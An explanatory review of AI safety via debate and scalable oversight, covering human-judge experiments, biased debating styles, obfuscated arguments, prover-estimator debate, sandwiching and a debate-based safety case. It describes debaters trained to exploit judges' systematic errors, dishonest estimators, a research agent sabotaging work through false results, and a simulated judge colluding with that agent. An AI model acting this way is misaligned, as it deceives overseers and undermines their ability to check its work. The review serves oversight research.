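Carro and colleagues chose ten developments on which they expected people to have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both the debates and the consultations, with three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant took part in only one session, so nothing they learned could carry over to another.

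Accuracy rose significantly among the 92 people in the debate condition, from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in consultancy, it fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet average confidence rose more in consultancy (from 57% to 73%) than in debate (from 58% to 68%).

Carro and colleagues report no direct test of whether debate beat consultancy for human judges. The final scores correspond to 53 correct answers out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy. This difference of 9 percentage points has a *p*-value of about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve. Judges who are guessing and happen to start below 50% will tend to move back towards it if they guess again.

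A fairer comparison looks separately at people who started with the right and the wrong answer.

| Method | Started wrong and switched to right | Started right and switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate mostly changed wrong answers, while consultancy changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. If half of each group had started with the right answer, these rates would have produced a final accuracy of about 62% with debate and 49% with consultancy. That difference is borderline statistically significant, and a larger experiment with equal starting accuracy could find a much smaller advantage for debate.

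Another 232 people read debates before taking part in group discussions. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 59% before the discussions began. Because they started near chance, their gain of about 8 points is probably a better estimate of debate's typical effect than the 16 points in the main comparison.

People's general beliefs still mattered after the debate. Those who initially believed the technology or discovery was real ended at 70% accuracy. Those who did not believe it improved from 20% to 44%, a large gain but still worse than guessing. Neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

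Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the statements without having experts check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a specialist might want to qualify. In a more specific pair, the US Army and the University of Hawai'i are printing either military equipment or tissue to treat soldiers, though in principle they could be doing both. If some of the official answers are doubtful, a judge who disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

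### Learning the subject or finding a simpler sign

The table compares judges who heard from one AI adviser with those who saw arguments for both answers.

| Experiment | Adviser is right | Accuracy before help | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | About 50% | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | 75% | 55% | 69% | 73% |
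| Carro and colleagues | About 50% | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |

The people with one adviser seem to be much better judges in Recchia and colleagues' experiment than in Rahman and colleagues'. In fact, their judging was probably similar. Rahman and colleagues' detailed results imply that consultancy judges accepted 84% of correct advice and rejected 37% of wrong advice. With an adviser that is right 75% of the time, the same rates would give an accuracy of

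0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%.

Recchia and colleagues' participants averaged 71% across both groups, and answered correctly in 37.5% of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong. The higher score therefore seems to come from a better adviser.

To test what judges learned from seeing both sides, Carro and colleagues asked 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate. These people were right 58% of the time, about as often as those who answered the question under debate. This could mean that they had learned something general, but 58% was not significantly better than chance in a group of this size.

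The questions also followed a simple pattern in which the true position on all ten topics was that the technology or discovery existed or was making progress, and the false position denied this. In a debate about US policy in the 1970s, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial flights in 1976. The other replied that nobody had achieved reliable supersonic flight, and that a country cannot ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who believes the first debater about Concorde can answer most other questions about supersonic aircraft without learning anything about aviation policy.

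This question depends less on expertise than the one about the helium balloon, because anyone can understand that Concorde flew. In the story experiments, a program confirmed that a quotation was real, but Carro and colleagues' judges had to decide which debater to believe about a fact they could not check. They may have relied on the exact date, or on how unlikely it seemed that a famous aircraft had never flown. Both pointed to the right answer in this case, but a dishonest debater can also supply exact dates.

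But judges do not always need to understand the subject. Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination so that a judge could catch a contradiction about the iceberg without understanding displacement. A sign of dishonesty is useful if a dishonest debater cannot avoid producing it and an honest one rarely does. Contradictions might meet this standard, but only if debaters cannot learn to lie consistently, while sources and dates don't meet it because both sides can offer them.

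### From individual verdicts to a training signal

A judge who is right in 58% to 70% of debates would reward the wrong answer in 30% to 42% of them, and is far less accurate than the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. But training can still work when the judge makes random mistakes, because the rewards average out over many debates. Barnes and colleagues point out that if honesty wins more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, honesty is the best way to play. In principle, a judge who is right 58% of the time could be good enough.

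Several judges could also vote on each debate. If every judge had the same chance of being right on every question and made mistakes independently, a majority of nine judges who are each 70% accurate would be right 90% of the time. Reaching the same 90% with judges who are 58% accurate would take about 63 judges.

Developers could instead keep only the confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues tried this on a pool of their participants who had read debates. Keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but discarded nearly three-quarters of the pool's verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' story experiment, the same approach kept most of the questions, and nearly all the remaining verdicts were right.

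These hopes depend on conditions that the experiments did not test. An average of 58% does not show that honesty wins against every dishonest strategy, because honest debaters could win easily against some arguments and regularly lose to others. The models used by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues also had not trained on judges' verdicts, so they had no opportunity to learn which arguments win most often. Barnes and colleagues also worried that if judges reward only complete honesty, training may never find the honest strategy, because a debater gains nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest.

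Judges' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, people's confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people. Everyone saw the same model answer to a given question, so a wrong answer could mislead most of them at once. If all judges got the same 70% of questions right, a panel of any size would also score 70%.

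## Debaters who gain from the judge's predictable mistakes

Judges make predictable mistakes on certain kinds of question or argument. Unlike random errors, these do not average out, and training debaters on judges' verdicts can make them more frequent. A debater earns a reward whenever a debate happens to end on a question that judges get wrong in its favour, so over thousands of debates it can learn to steer towards such questions, even if nobody knows in advance which they are.

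### Why 99% accuracy may not be enough

Suppose an answer splits into 1,000 small checks, such as whether one clause limits another. The judge gets 990 of them right and always gets the other ten wrong. A debater with a wrong answer has to make a false claim on one of these checks, and the debate narrows to that check. If the check is picked at random, the judge accepts the false claim 1% of the time.

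However, a debater can often defend a wrong answer in several ways, each of which puts the false claim at a different check. A debater that has learned which checks the judge gets wrong needs only one of them to be available. The table assumes that the available checks are a random sample of the 1,000.

| Checks where the debater could make its false claim | Chance that at least one of them fools the judge |
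|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 300 | 97% |

An experimenter who tested the judge on randomly chosen checks would measure the same 99% accuracy in every row. The experiments with human judges described so far did not train AI debaters on those judges' verdicts, so their results may be closer to the first row than to the last.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters could bring them. People may be wrong on only a small share of the questions they normally meet, but most of the debaters' questions could fall within that share. Developers can find out which questions the debaters bring by running them, but still have to assume something about how often people answer those questions correctly.

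In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, the former debating champion David Africa recalls competitive debaters who misused phrases like "structural reasons" or talked very fast because judges rewarded it. He says he saw something similar in a few AI debate experiments, but gives no figures. The post itself describes AI critics that saved their best criticism for the final turn, when the other side could no longer answer.

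### Detective stories argued in a biased style

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater's style can sway human judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent person whom readers of the story had suspected most. Both debaters had the whole story, while the judges knew only what the debaters told them.

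Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which either the debater accusing the culprit or its opponent used a style meant to exploit a judge's bias. The four styles were anchoring on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon and greater length. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

The styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would normally win half the verdicts would win about 59% if it used such a style. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, and too few people read each style to show which works best. Jargon, which can make circular explanations more satisfying outside debate, had an estimated effect of 7.2 points.

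Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models and kept only those in which the style won over at least one model and put off none, so the average effect of such styles is probably smaller than 8.6 points. But training debaters on verdicts also selects whatever persuades, with many more attempts and directly on the judges the debater has to persuade. Liu and colleagues told the debaters which style to use, so they did not test whether training would produce these styles.

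The shift also helped debaters who were accusing the real culprit. If both sides learned to use a style equally well, its effects might cancel out. The danger is greater with a style that suits only the dishonest side. Fallacious reasoning may be such a style, since an honest debater usually has a better argument.

Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder. If the two groups were about the same size, judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. Judges with so little idea of the answer may be easier to sway than judges who have strong evidence.

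Recognising a biased style might offer some protection. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

### Errors that neither debater can find

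A dishonest debater can also win even if the judge makes no mistakes, by using obfuscated arguments, a problem the OpenAI physics debates left unsolved. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about prime numbers to explain the problem.

A small version uses the number 91. If an odd number *n* is prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This proves that 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself without revealing it.

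Suppose a dishonest debater says that 91 is prime and splits this into two claims: no number from 2 to 5 divides it, and no number from 6 to 9 does. (If 91 were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and 9.) The opponent disputes the second claim by pointing to 7, and the judge does the division.

Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. A computer can still show quickly that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The opponent has to pick a range, which the dishonest debater then divides into ten smaller ones. An opponent who guesses has a one in ten chance of being right in each of about 300 rounds. The debate would almost certainly end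 at a number that is not a factor, and the judge would correctly say so and declare the dishonest debater the winner.

The judge could instead believe an opponent who says there is an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say this about any long argument, including a correct one.

### Prover-estimator debate step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the error. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true.

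1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer. The prover gets a small reward that depends on how far the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
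4. If these probabilities show that the earlier one was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If it was wrong in the other direction, the prover loses points. The estimator's score is always the reverse.
5. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim that is left, and the prover wins or loses points according to how far the estimator's probability was from that verdict.

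In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, so it gives each of them 90%. Suppose the prover picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the truth then comes out. The claim is true nine times in ten, which earns the prover 10 points, and false one time in ten, which costs it 90. On average the prover gains

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

The prover can profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is. In an obfuscated argument, it doesn't.

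However, a dishonest estimator can use the same uncertainty against a correct argument. Suppose the number is prime and the estimator gives this a probability of 0%. When the prover splits the claim into ten true subclaims, the estimator gives each of them 90% and insists that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing in that round. An error of 100 percentage points has become ten errors of 10 points, and further rounds can make them smaller.

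The proof therefore requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the larger claim has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. By contrast, a mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps can have a 1% chance of error in each step and still be certain to contain an error. The researchers suggest that computers could check mathematical claims separately.

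Stability also makes training practical. With ten claims per round and six rounds, an opponent who challenged claims at random would find a single error about once in a million debates. If *ρ* is 4, useful rewards should appear after about 4,000 (4⁶) debates.

The proof depends on several other assumptions. An honest prover must know the right answer to every smaller claim. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover, by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of claims per round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time. Training must reach an equilibrium in which the prover does as well as it can against an estimator that responds well to whatever the prover does.

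The method rejects a correct answer if it has no stable argument, which is safer than accepting a false one. But the guarantee holds on average over a set of questions, so a small share of wrong answers could still be concentrated in one subject. A revision in July 2026 also corrected an error in the proof's original definition of stability, replacing conditional probabilities with the probability of error in each claim on its own.

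In the proof, the person in the last round is an oracle, meaning that their answers count as the truth. If judges predictably get some final claims wrong, an honest estimator can lose points for a correct probability, and a dishonest prover can learn to end debates on those claims.

### How few judgements a debate needs

Human attention is scarce, so it would help if judges had to read only a little of each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how few bits (single 0s or 1s) a judge needs to read.

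Their main method is a form of cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. Each step combines two bits into one by a simple rule. The judge reads which step the second debater has chosen, then the two bits that go into it and the one that comes out. For a computation with *s* steps, the judge reads at most

log₂(*s*) + 3

bits. With a million steps, this is about 20 bits to identify the step and three to check it.

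More generally, the researchers proved that for any problem debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They conclude that for a question a million bits long, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits. This is close to the minimum when every bit of the question matters, though harder problems can need a fixed multiple of it. For example, if checking the debate takes a trillion steps, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still far fewer than the question contains.

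The judge in this proof is a machine that reads every bit correctly and knows the rule for every step, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. A person who read each of 23 bits with 99% accuracy would read all of them correctly only about 79% of the time. Rereading would fix random errors, but it wouldn't help a judge who misunderstood the rule.

In the flooded cellar case, debaters could narrow sixty pages of policy to whether "notwithstanding clause 4" means that clause 19 limits clause 4 or the reverse. A judge who misunderstands "notwithstanding" will give the wrong verdict even with so little to read. The short debate may even make the mistake matter more, because the verdict now depends entirely on that one judgement.

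People may also find it hard to judge a fragment of a debate. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still settle very hard problems, but the researchers suspected that people would make more errors when judging this way.

### What the proofs leave to the judge

More recent theory, such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), still assumes that human judgement is an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each question. In proofs that rely on this assumption, people's answers to small questions determine what counts as the right answer to the large one. At best, the proofs show that a debate reaches the conclusion people would reach by answering every small question themselves.

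Irving describes debate as a fast way to evaluate a huge computation that uses human judgments along the way. He points out that if people are biased, the full computation may be unsafe even before debate shortens it.

The pieces of a split question may also be hard to judge. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current methods assume that one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. The paper gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true in safety research is an open question.

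### Research on systematic human error

Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spoke about this problem in March 2026. He found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call for a research programme on the weaknesses of human supervision, including biased judgement and the difficulty of checking work that requires expertise the supervisor lacks.

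UK AISI's own agenda treats this as a problem of designing rules that produce good training signals from imperfect judges. Its *Cognitive Science* considers a model in training that knows more than the people who rate it and more than any AI assistant they use. It invites researchers to study, among other things, which questions to a model best reveal its mistakes and whether people can tell which of their own judgements to trust. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, offers grants for this work.

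In its agenda, the institute also asks researchers to try prover-estimator debate with people in the AI systems' roles, since nobody had yet tested it in practice. It wants experiments on whether small changes to what people see greatly change the outcome, because the proof depends on stability.

Irving's 2025 proposal would change the rules of debate to allow for a judge who is sometimes wrong. One debater defends a claim, and the opponent may overrule the judge's answers on a limited share of questions, such as 1%. If the judge is wrong on no more than that share, the opponent can overrule every mistake. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, the first debater then wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

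However, the limit has to refer to a particular set of questions, so the difference between the questions people normally meet and those debaters bring them matters again. In a comment on the proposal, the researcher Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions with no known answers. He pointed out that the questions relevant to one dispute may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the opponent could overrule every answer that matters without exceeding the limit, and even a correct argument would lose.

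Replies to the comment suggested estimating the error rate by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. Another suggestion was to raise the limit until the AI system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The resulting limit would be workable but could still be lower than the judge's real error rate.

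## Errors in the way human judges are tested

Researchers must know the right answers to measure how often judges are wrong. This exposes them to the curse of knowledge, like the students who had already seen the change in the picture and overestimated how many classmates would find it. No debate experiment described here measured this bias in the researchers, so its effect on them is inferred from evidence about trial judges and other assessors who know how a case turned out.

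### Assessors who know the outcome

A court deciding whether someone was negligent must ask whether that person could have foreseen the harm, although everyone in the courtroom knows it happened. In 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German trial judges a criminal case and told only some of them the outcome. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that those who knew the outcome considered it more foreseeable, which made them more likely to find the defendant negligent. The two groups did not differ significantly in how foreseeable they considered harm in general.

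These trial judges had at most eight years of experience, and earlier studies of the profession had mixed results. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) concludes that trial judges sometimes resist errors that other adults make but are still vulnerable to systematic ones. It also warns that researchers tend to look for trial judges' failings, which probably makes the judges seem worse than they are.

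Radiologists face the same problem when a patient sues over a missed tumour. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even jurors can see it, so they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. A flaw in a debater's argument may look just as obvious to a researcher who already knows which side is wrong.

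Bodenhausen's experiment in *Second Guessing the Jury* comes closest to the task of a researcher who reads a debate and asks what a judge should have concluded from it. People read the evidence from a criminal trial and predicted the outcome. Those who had already learned the verdict shifted their predictions toward it, at least when the defendant did not fit a stereotype.

### What the answer key can distort

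This bias probably has little effect on a judge's measured accuracy, which is a count of verdicts that match the answer key, but it is more likely to distort explanations of the judge's mistakes. When Michael and colleagues read their failed debates, they concluded that some judges had missed a clear argument. The researchers already knew the right answer, however, and an argument can seem clearer to someone who does. If some of those arguments were obscure, the fault lay with the debater who wrote them, and telling judges to be more careful would not help. According to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, safety experts similarly worry that hindsight can lead accident investigators to write reports that teach less about preventing the next accident.

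The curse of knowledge can also affect the choice of questions. A researcher who wants questions that are hard but fair may overestimate how many of them a non-expert could settle. In the story experiments from 2023 onwards, researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions based on how well real readers had answered them. Researchers who write their own questions have to rely on intuition unless they test the questions first.

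A simple check is to ask colleagues who do not know the answers to predict the judges' verdicts. For example, two randomly chosen groups of colleagues could read the same debate about whether an insurance policy covers a flooded cellar, with only one group knowing that it does not.

| Who predicts | Predicted share of judges who answer no |
|---|---|
| Colleagues who know the answer | 80% |
| Colleagues who do not | 60% |
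| Actual share | 55% |

The 20-point gap between the groups is the effect of knowing the answer, equivalent to a bias weight *w* of 0.5. The remaining 5 points have some other cause. People who did not know the solution to Loewenstein et al.'s puzzle still underestimated how long others would take to solve it, so uninformed colleagues can also be wrong. The check also fails if the colleagues are expert enough to work out the answer themselves.

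Researchers could explain failed debates in a similar way, by mixing them with successful ones, hiding the answers and verdicts, and asking colleagues to mark every argument they find clear. Oeberst and Goeckenjan similarly suggest showing expert witnesses in medical negligence cases only what the doctor knew at the time. Hiding the answer is probably more reliable than trying to disregard it. *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (Conklin, 2022) quotes a 2002 study that described attempts to find effective remedies as "largely unsuccessful".

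### Sandwiching

Even a researcher with no hindsight bias needs a way to test whether non-experts can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give only sound medical advice. The aim is to find methods that non-experts could trust on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to score the work of a model that surpasses the experts.

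Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU collection, and another had five minutes to answer each question about a long story. Each group had five members and answered 100 questions with the model, then another 100 without it.

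| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than the model alone or people alone, but they were often too confident. Even when the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

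Bowman and colleagues report results for only four of the five people in each group. They removed the best performer from each because these two people scored 84% and 89% without the model, too high to count as the non-experts that sandwiching requires. Including them would have raised the averages for people alone to about 63% and 57% and made the model's help look smaller. The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could learn which strategies worked. Someone supervising a superhuman model would not have this feedback, but it seems to have made little difference here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

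Participants described strategies such as asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, or restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. However, Recchia and colleagues found in the same data that longer conversations about exam questions more often ended in mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same team, with 3.6 messages when participants were right and 5.8 when they were wrong. If cross-examination had produced the gain, longer conversations might have been expected to help. The pattern fits a simpler strategy of deferring to the model when participants did not know the answer.

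A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Each exam question had four options, so someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest will score *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). People scored 57.2% alone, which makes *k* about 43%. With simple prompting, the model also scored 57.2%. If people had answered what they knew and copied the model on everything else, they would have scored

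0.43 + 0.57 × 57.2% ≈ 76%,

almost exactly what they achieved. This is probably too generous to the strategy, because it assumes that the model does as well on questions people cannot answer as on those they can. The correlation is not conclusive either, since people naturally spend longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong.

For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, almost five points less than people achieved. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the length of a conversation and its accuracy. Participants lacked time to read the story, but they could ask the model for a quotation, look for it in the text, and understand what they found. They may therefore have done some real checking.

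Sandwiching becomes harder to arrange as models improve, because it requires experts who outperform the model. On GPQA, experts now score almost 30 points lower than the leading model. Researchers therefore need harder tasks, weaker models, or answer keys that took experts much longer to produce than a normal test allows.

### The dispute over consultancy

Sandwiching compares people with experts, but most debate experiments compare debate with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to the comparison with consultancy in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They argue that if the consultant's side is assigned at random, debate's advantage may only mean that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side half the time. They don't accept open consultancy as a substitute either, because a judge who always agrees with a truthful model will score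 very well.

They propose asking how much better an AI system does by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Let *p*ᵣ be the probability that the judge gives to the right answer when the system argues for it, and *p*ᵥ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the system argues for that. The "agent score difference" is

log(*p*ᵣ) − log(*p*ᵥ).

If the judge believes an honest system with a probability of 0.8 and a lying one with a probability of 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 0.29. A positive value means that honesty is the better strategy. The measure does not depend on how often today's models choose to be honest, which may not predict how often future models will.

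In practice they use a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to 2(*p*ᵣ − *p*ᵥ). This makes the dispute smaller than it first appears. When a consultant argues for each answer equally often, the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer is

½*p*ᵣ + ½(1 − *p*ᵥ) = ½ + ½(*p*ᵣ − *p*ᵥ).

Both measures therefore rank methods in the same order. Random consultancy does measure whether the judge rewards honesty, if researchers average the judge's probabilities instead of only counting verdicts. The objection is more serious for open consultancy, where high accuracy may come entirely from the model.

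Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Scores can range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy did far worse than leaving the judge alone, so debate's win over consultancy is weak evidence that debate helps the judge. Debate's advantage over the judge alone was modest, equivalent to raising the average probability of the right answer from about 81% to between 84% and 86%. A single argument without questions did much less harm than consultancy, so the researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But they also gave the consultants different instructions, including that it did not matter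 whether their arguments were correct, which could explain some of the difference.

The choice of baseline depends on what the experiment is for. Someone deciding whether to add a second AI system to an ordinary chatbot needs to know whether debate beats open consultancy, while someone choosing a training method needs to know whether honesty makes an AI system more likely to convince the judge. A study can answer both questions if it reports separately how often judges accept right and wrong answers. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, for example, the gap between these two rates was about 21 percentage points in consultancy and 40 in debate.

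Even when honesty has the advantage on average, lying can still be the better strategy on some questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend that future studies also look at the worst cases, since a single harmful answer that gets past the judge could cause a disaster.

### Language models as substitute judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a weak language model to judge a stronger one. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images, using about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat direct answering when the judge could not see a text that the debaters had, but it had little or no advantage over direct answering on the other tasks.

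Kenton and colleagues also let one debater choose its side. When it chose the wrong side, judges were misled much less often in debate than in open consultancy, though they were slightly less accurate in debate when it chose the right one. Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges had seen few debates in training and might be unusually bad at evaluating them, and they called for comparisons with human judges.

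Elasky and colleagues used newer models than that experiment did and, in 2026, found a possible reason for the mixed results. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. The researchers scored the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions separately and averaged the two scores, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything.

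Debate improved this average by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable.

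A leading model would probably meet the first condition easily with a non-expert human judge. The second is more doubtful. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can run the program to check. But a judge who is told that a court would read clause 19 differently may have no way to test that claim, and may treat it as a juror treats an expert's testimony.

Carro and colleagues also tested model judges on the questions they had given to people. People became more accurate after reading a debate, but the models' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite significant. Much of this difference between people and models may come from the models' high starting accuracy, which left them less room to improve. That accuracy is also a reason for caution about using models in place of non-expert human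 judges. These models were weaker than the debaters, but they were not non-experts, since they knew far more about fusion or supersonic aircraft than the people did.

An AI judge that substitutes for people also needs to make the same mistakes they do, and similar accuracy does not guarantee this. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, different things seemed to persuade people and AI judges. AI judges are useful for trying out many rules cheaply, as long as researchers then give a sample of the same debates to people and compare the verdicts question by question.

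### What a safety case assumes about people

Training a model through debate would take far more verdicts than people could give, so developers would need a model that imitates human judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes such a model in its plan. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper sketches one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

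The argument has four main claims:

- training has taught the agent to play the debate game well
- playing it well means giving correct answers most of the time
- continued training keeps the agent's error rate low while it is in use
- the agent cannot cause a disaster with the few errors that remain.

The second claim involves human judgement. Buhl and colleagues treat debate as a shortcut through the full tree of arguments, with a simulated human judge settling each branch. This makes the agent honest only if judging the whole tree would mostly reach the truth, which requires limits on how often people are systematically wrong and how often the simulation systematically differs from them. If people were wrong on up to 2% of questions and the simulation differed from them on up to 3%, the simulated judge could be wrong on up to 5%.

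The researchers propose using trial debates to measure people's systematic errors, but they list several reasons this might fail. People who judge well in mathematics, where others can check the answer, may judge badly in areas where nobody can. People may also have biases that no one has thought to look for. It is also unclear how small the error has to be. Finally, the simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent people, perhaps in collusion with the agent it is judging.

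The experiments described so far do not measure how often judges make systematic errors, which this argument depends on. Most of them report average accuracy, which combines random and systematic errors. To separate the two, researchers would have to give each debate to many judges and look for questions that most of them get wrong. They would also have to use questions like those the trained agent would raise. Trial debates also depend on an answer key, so hindsight could affect which questions researchers include and which mistakes they dismiss as careless.

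Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure, although they hoped that people would be less biased about AI research than about moral or emotional questions. A year later, three of them were more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which argues that safety research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much several pieces of evidence prove together.

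Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance could be as high as 30%. A judge might therefore correctly approve every test and still be badly wrong about the model. According to the paper, debate has no good solution to this yet.

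## Measures that help explainers and judges

A measure helps only if it addresses the error that caused the wrong verdict. For example, telling a debater what the judge knows doesn't help a judge who follows the argument but believes it because it sounds confident. The table sorts the main measures by the error they address.

| Error | Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer misjudges the listener | Data about the listener's knowledge | Experiments on people, outside debate |
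| The explainer's solution is too hard to check | Training against a weaker checker | Experiments on models and people |
| The judge wrongly feels they understand | A test before the verdict | None from debate |
| The judge misses flaws in the argument | Feedback and written criteria | Experiments on people, mostly outside debate |
| The argument is too much to check at once | Splitting it into small checks | Theory, simulations with models, a few experiments on people |
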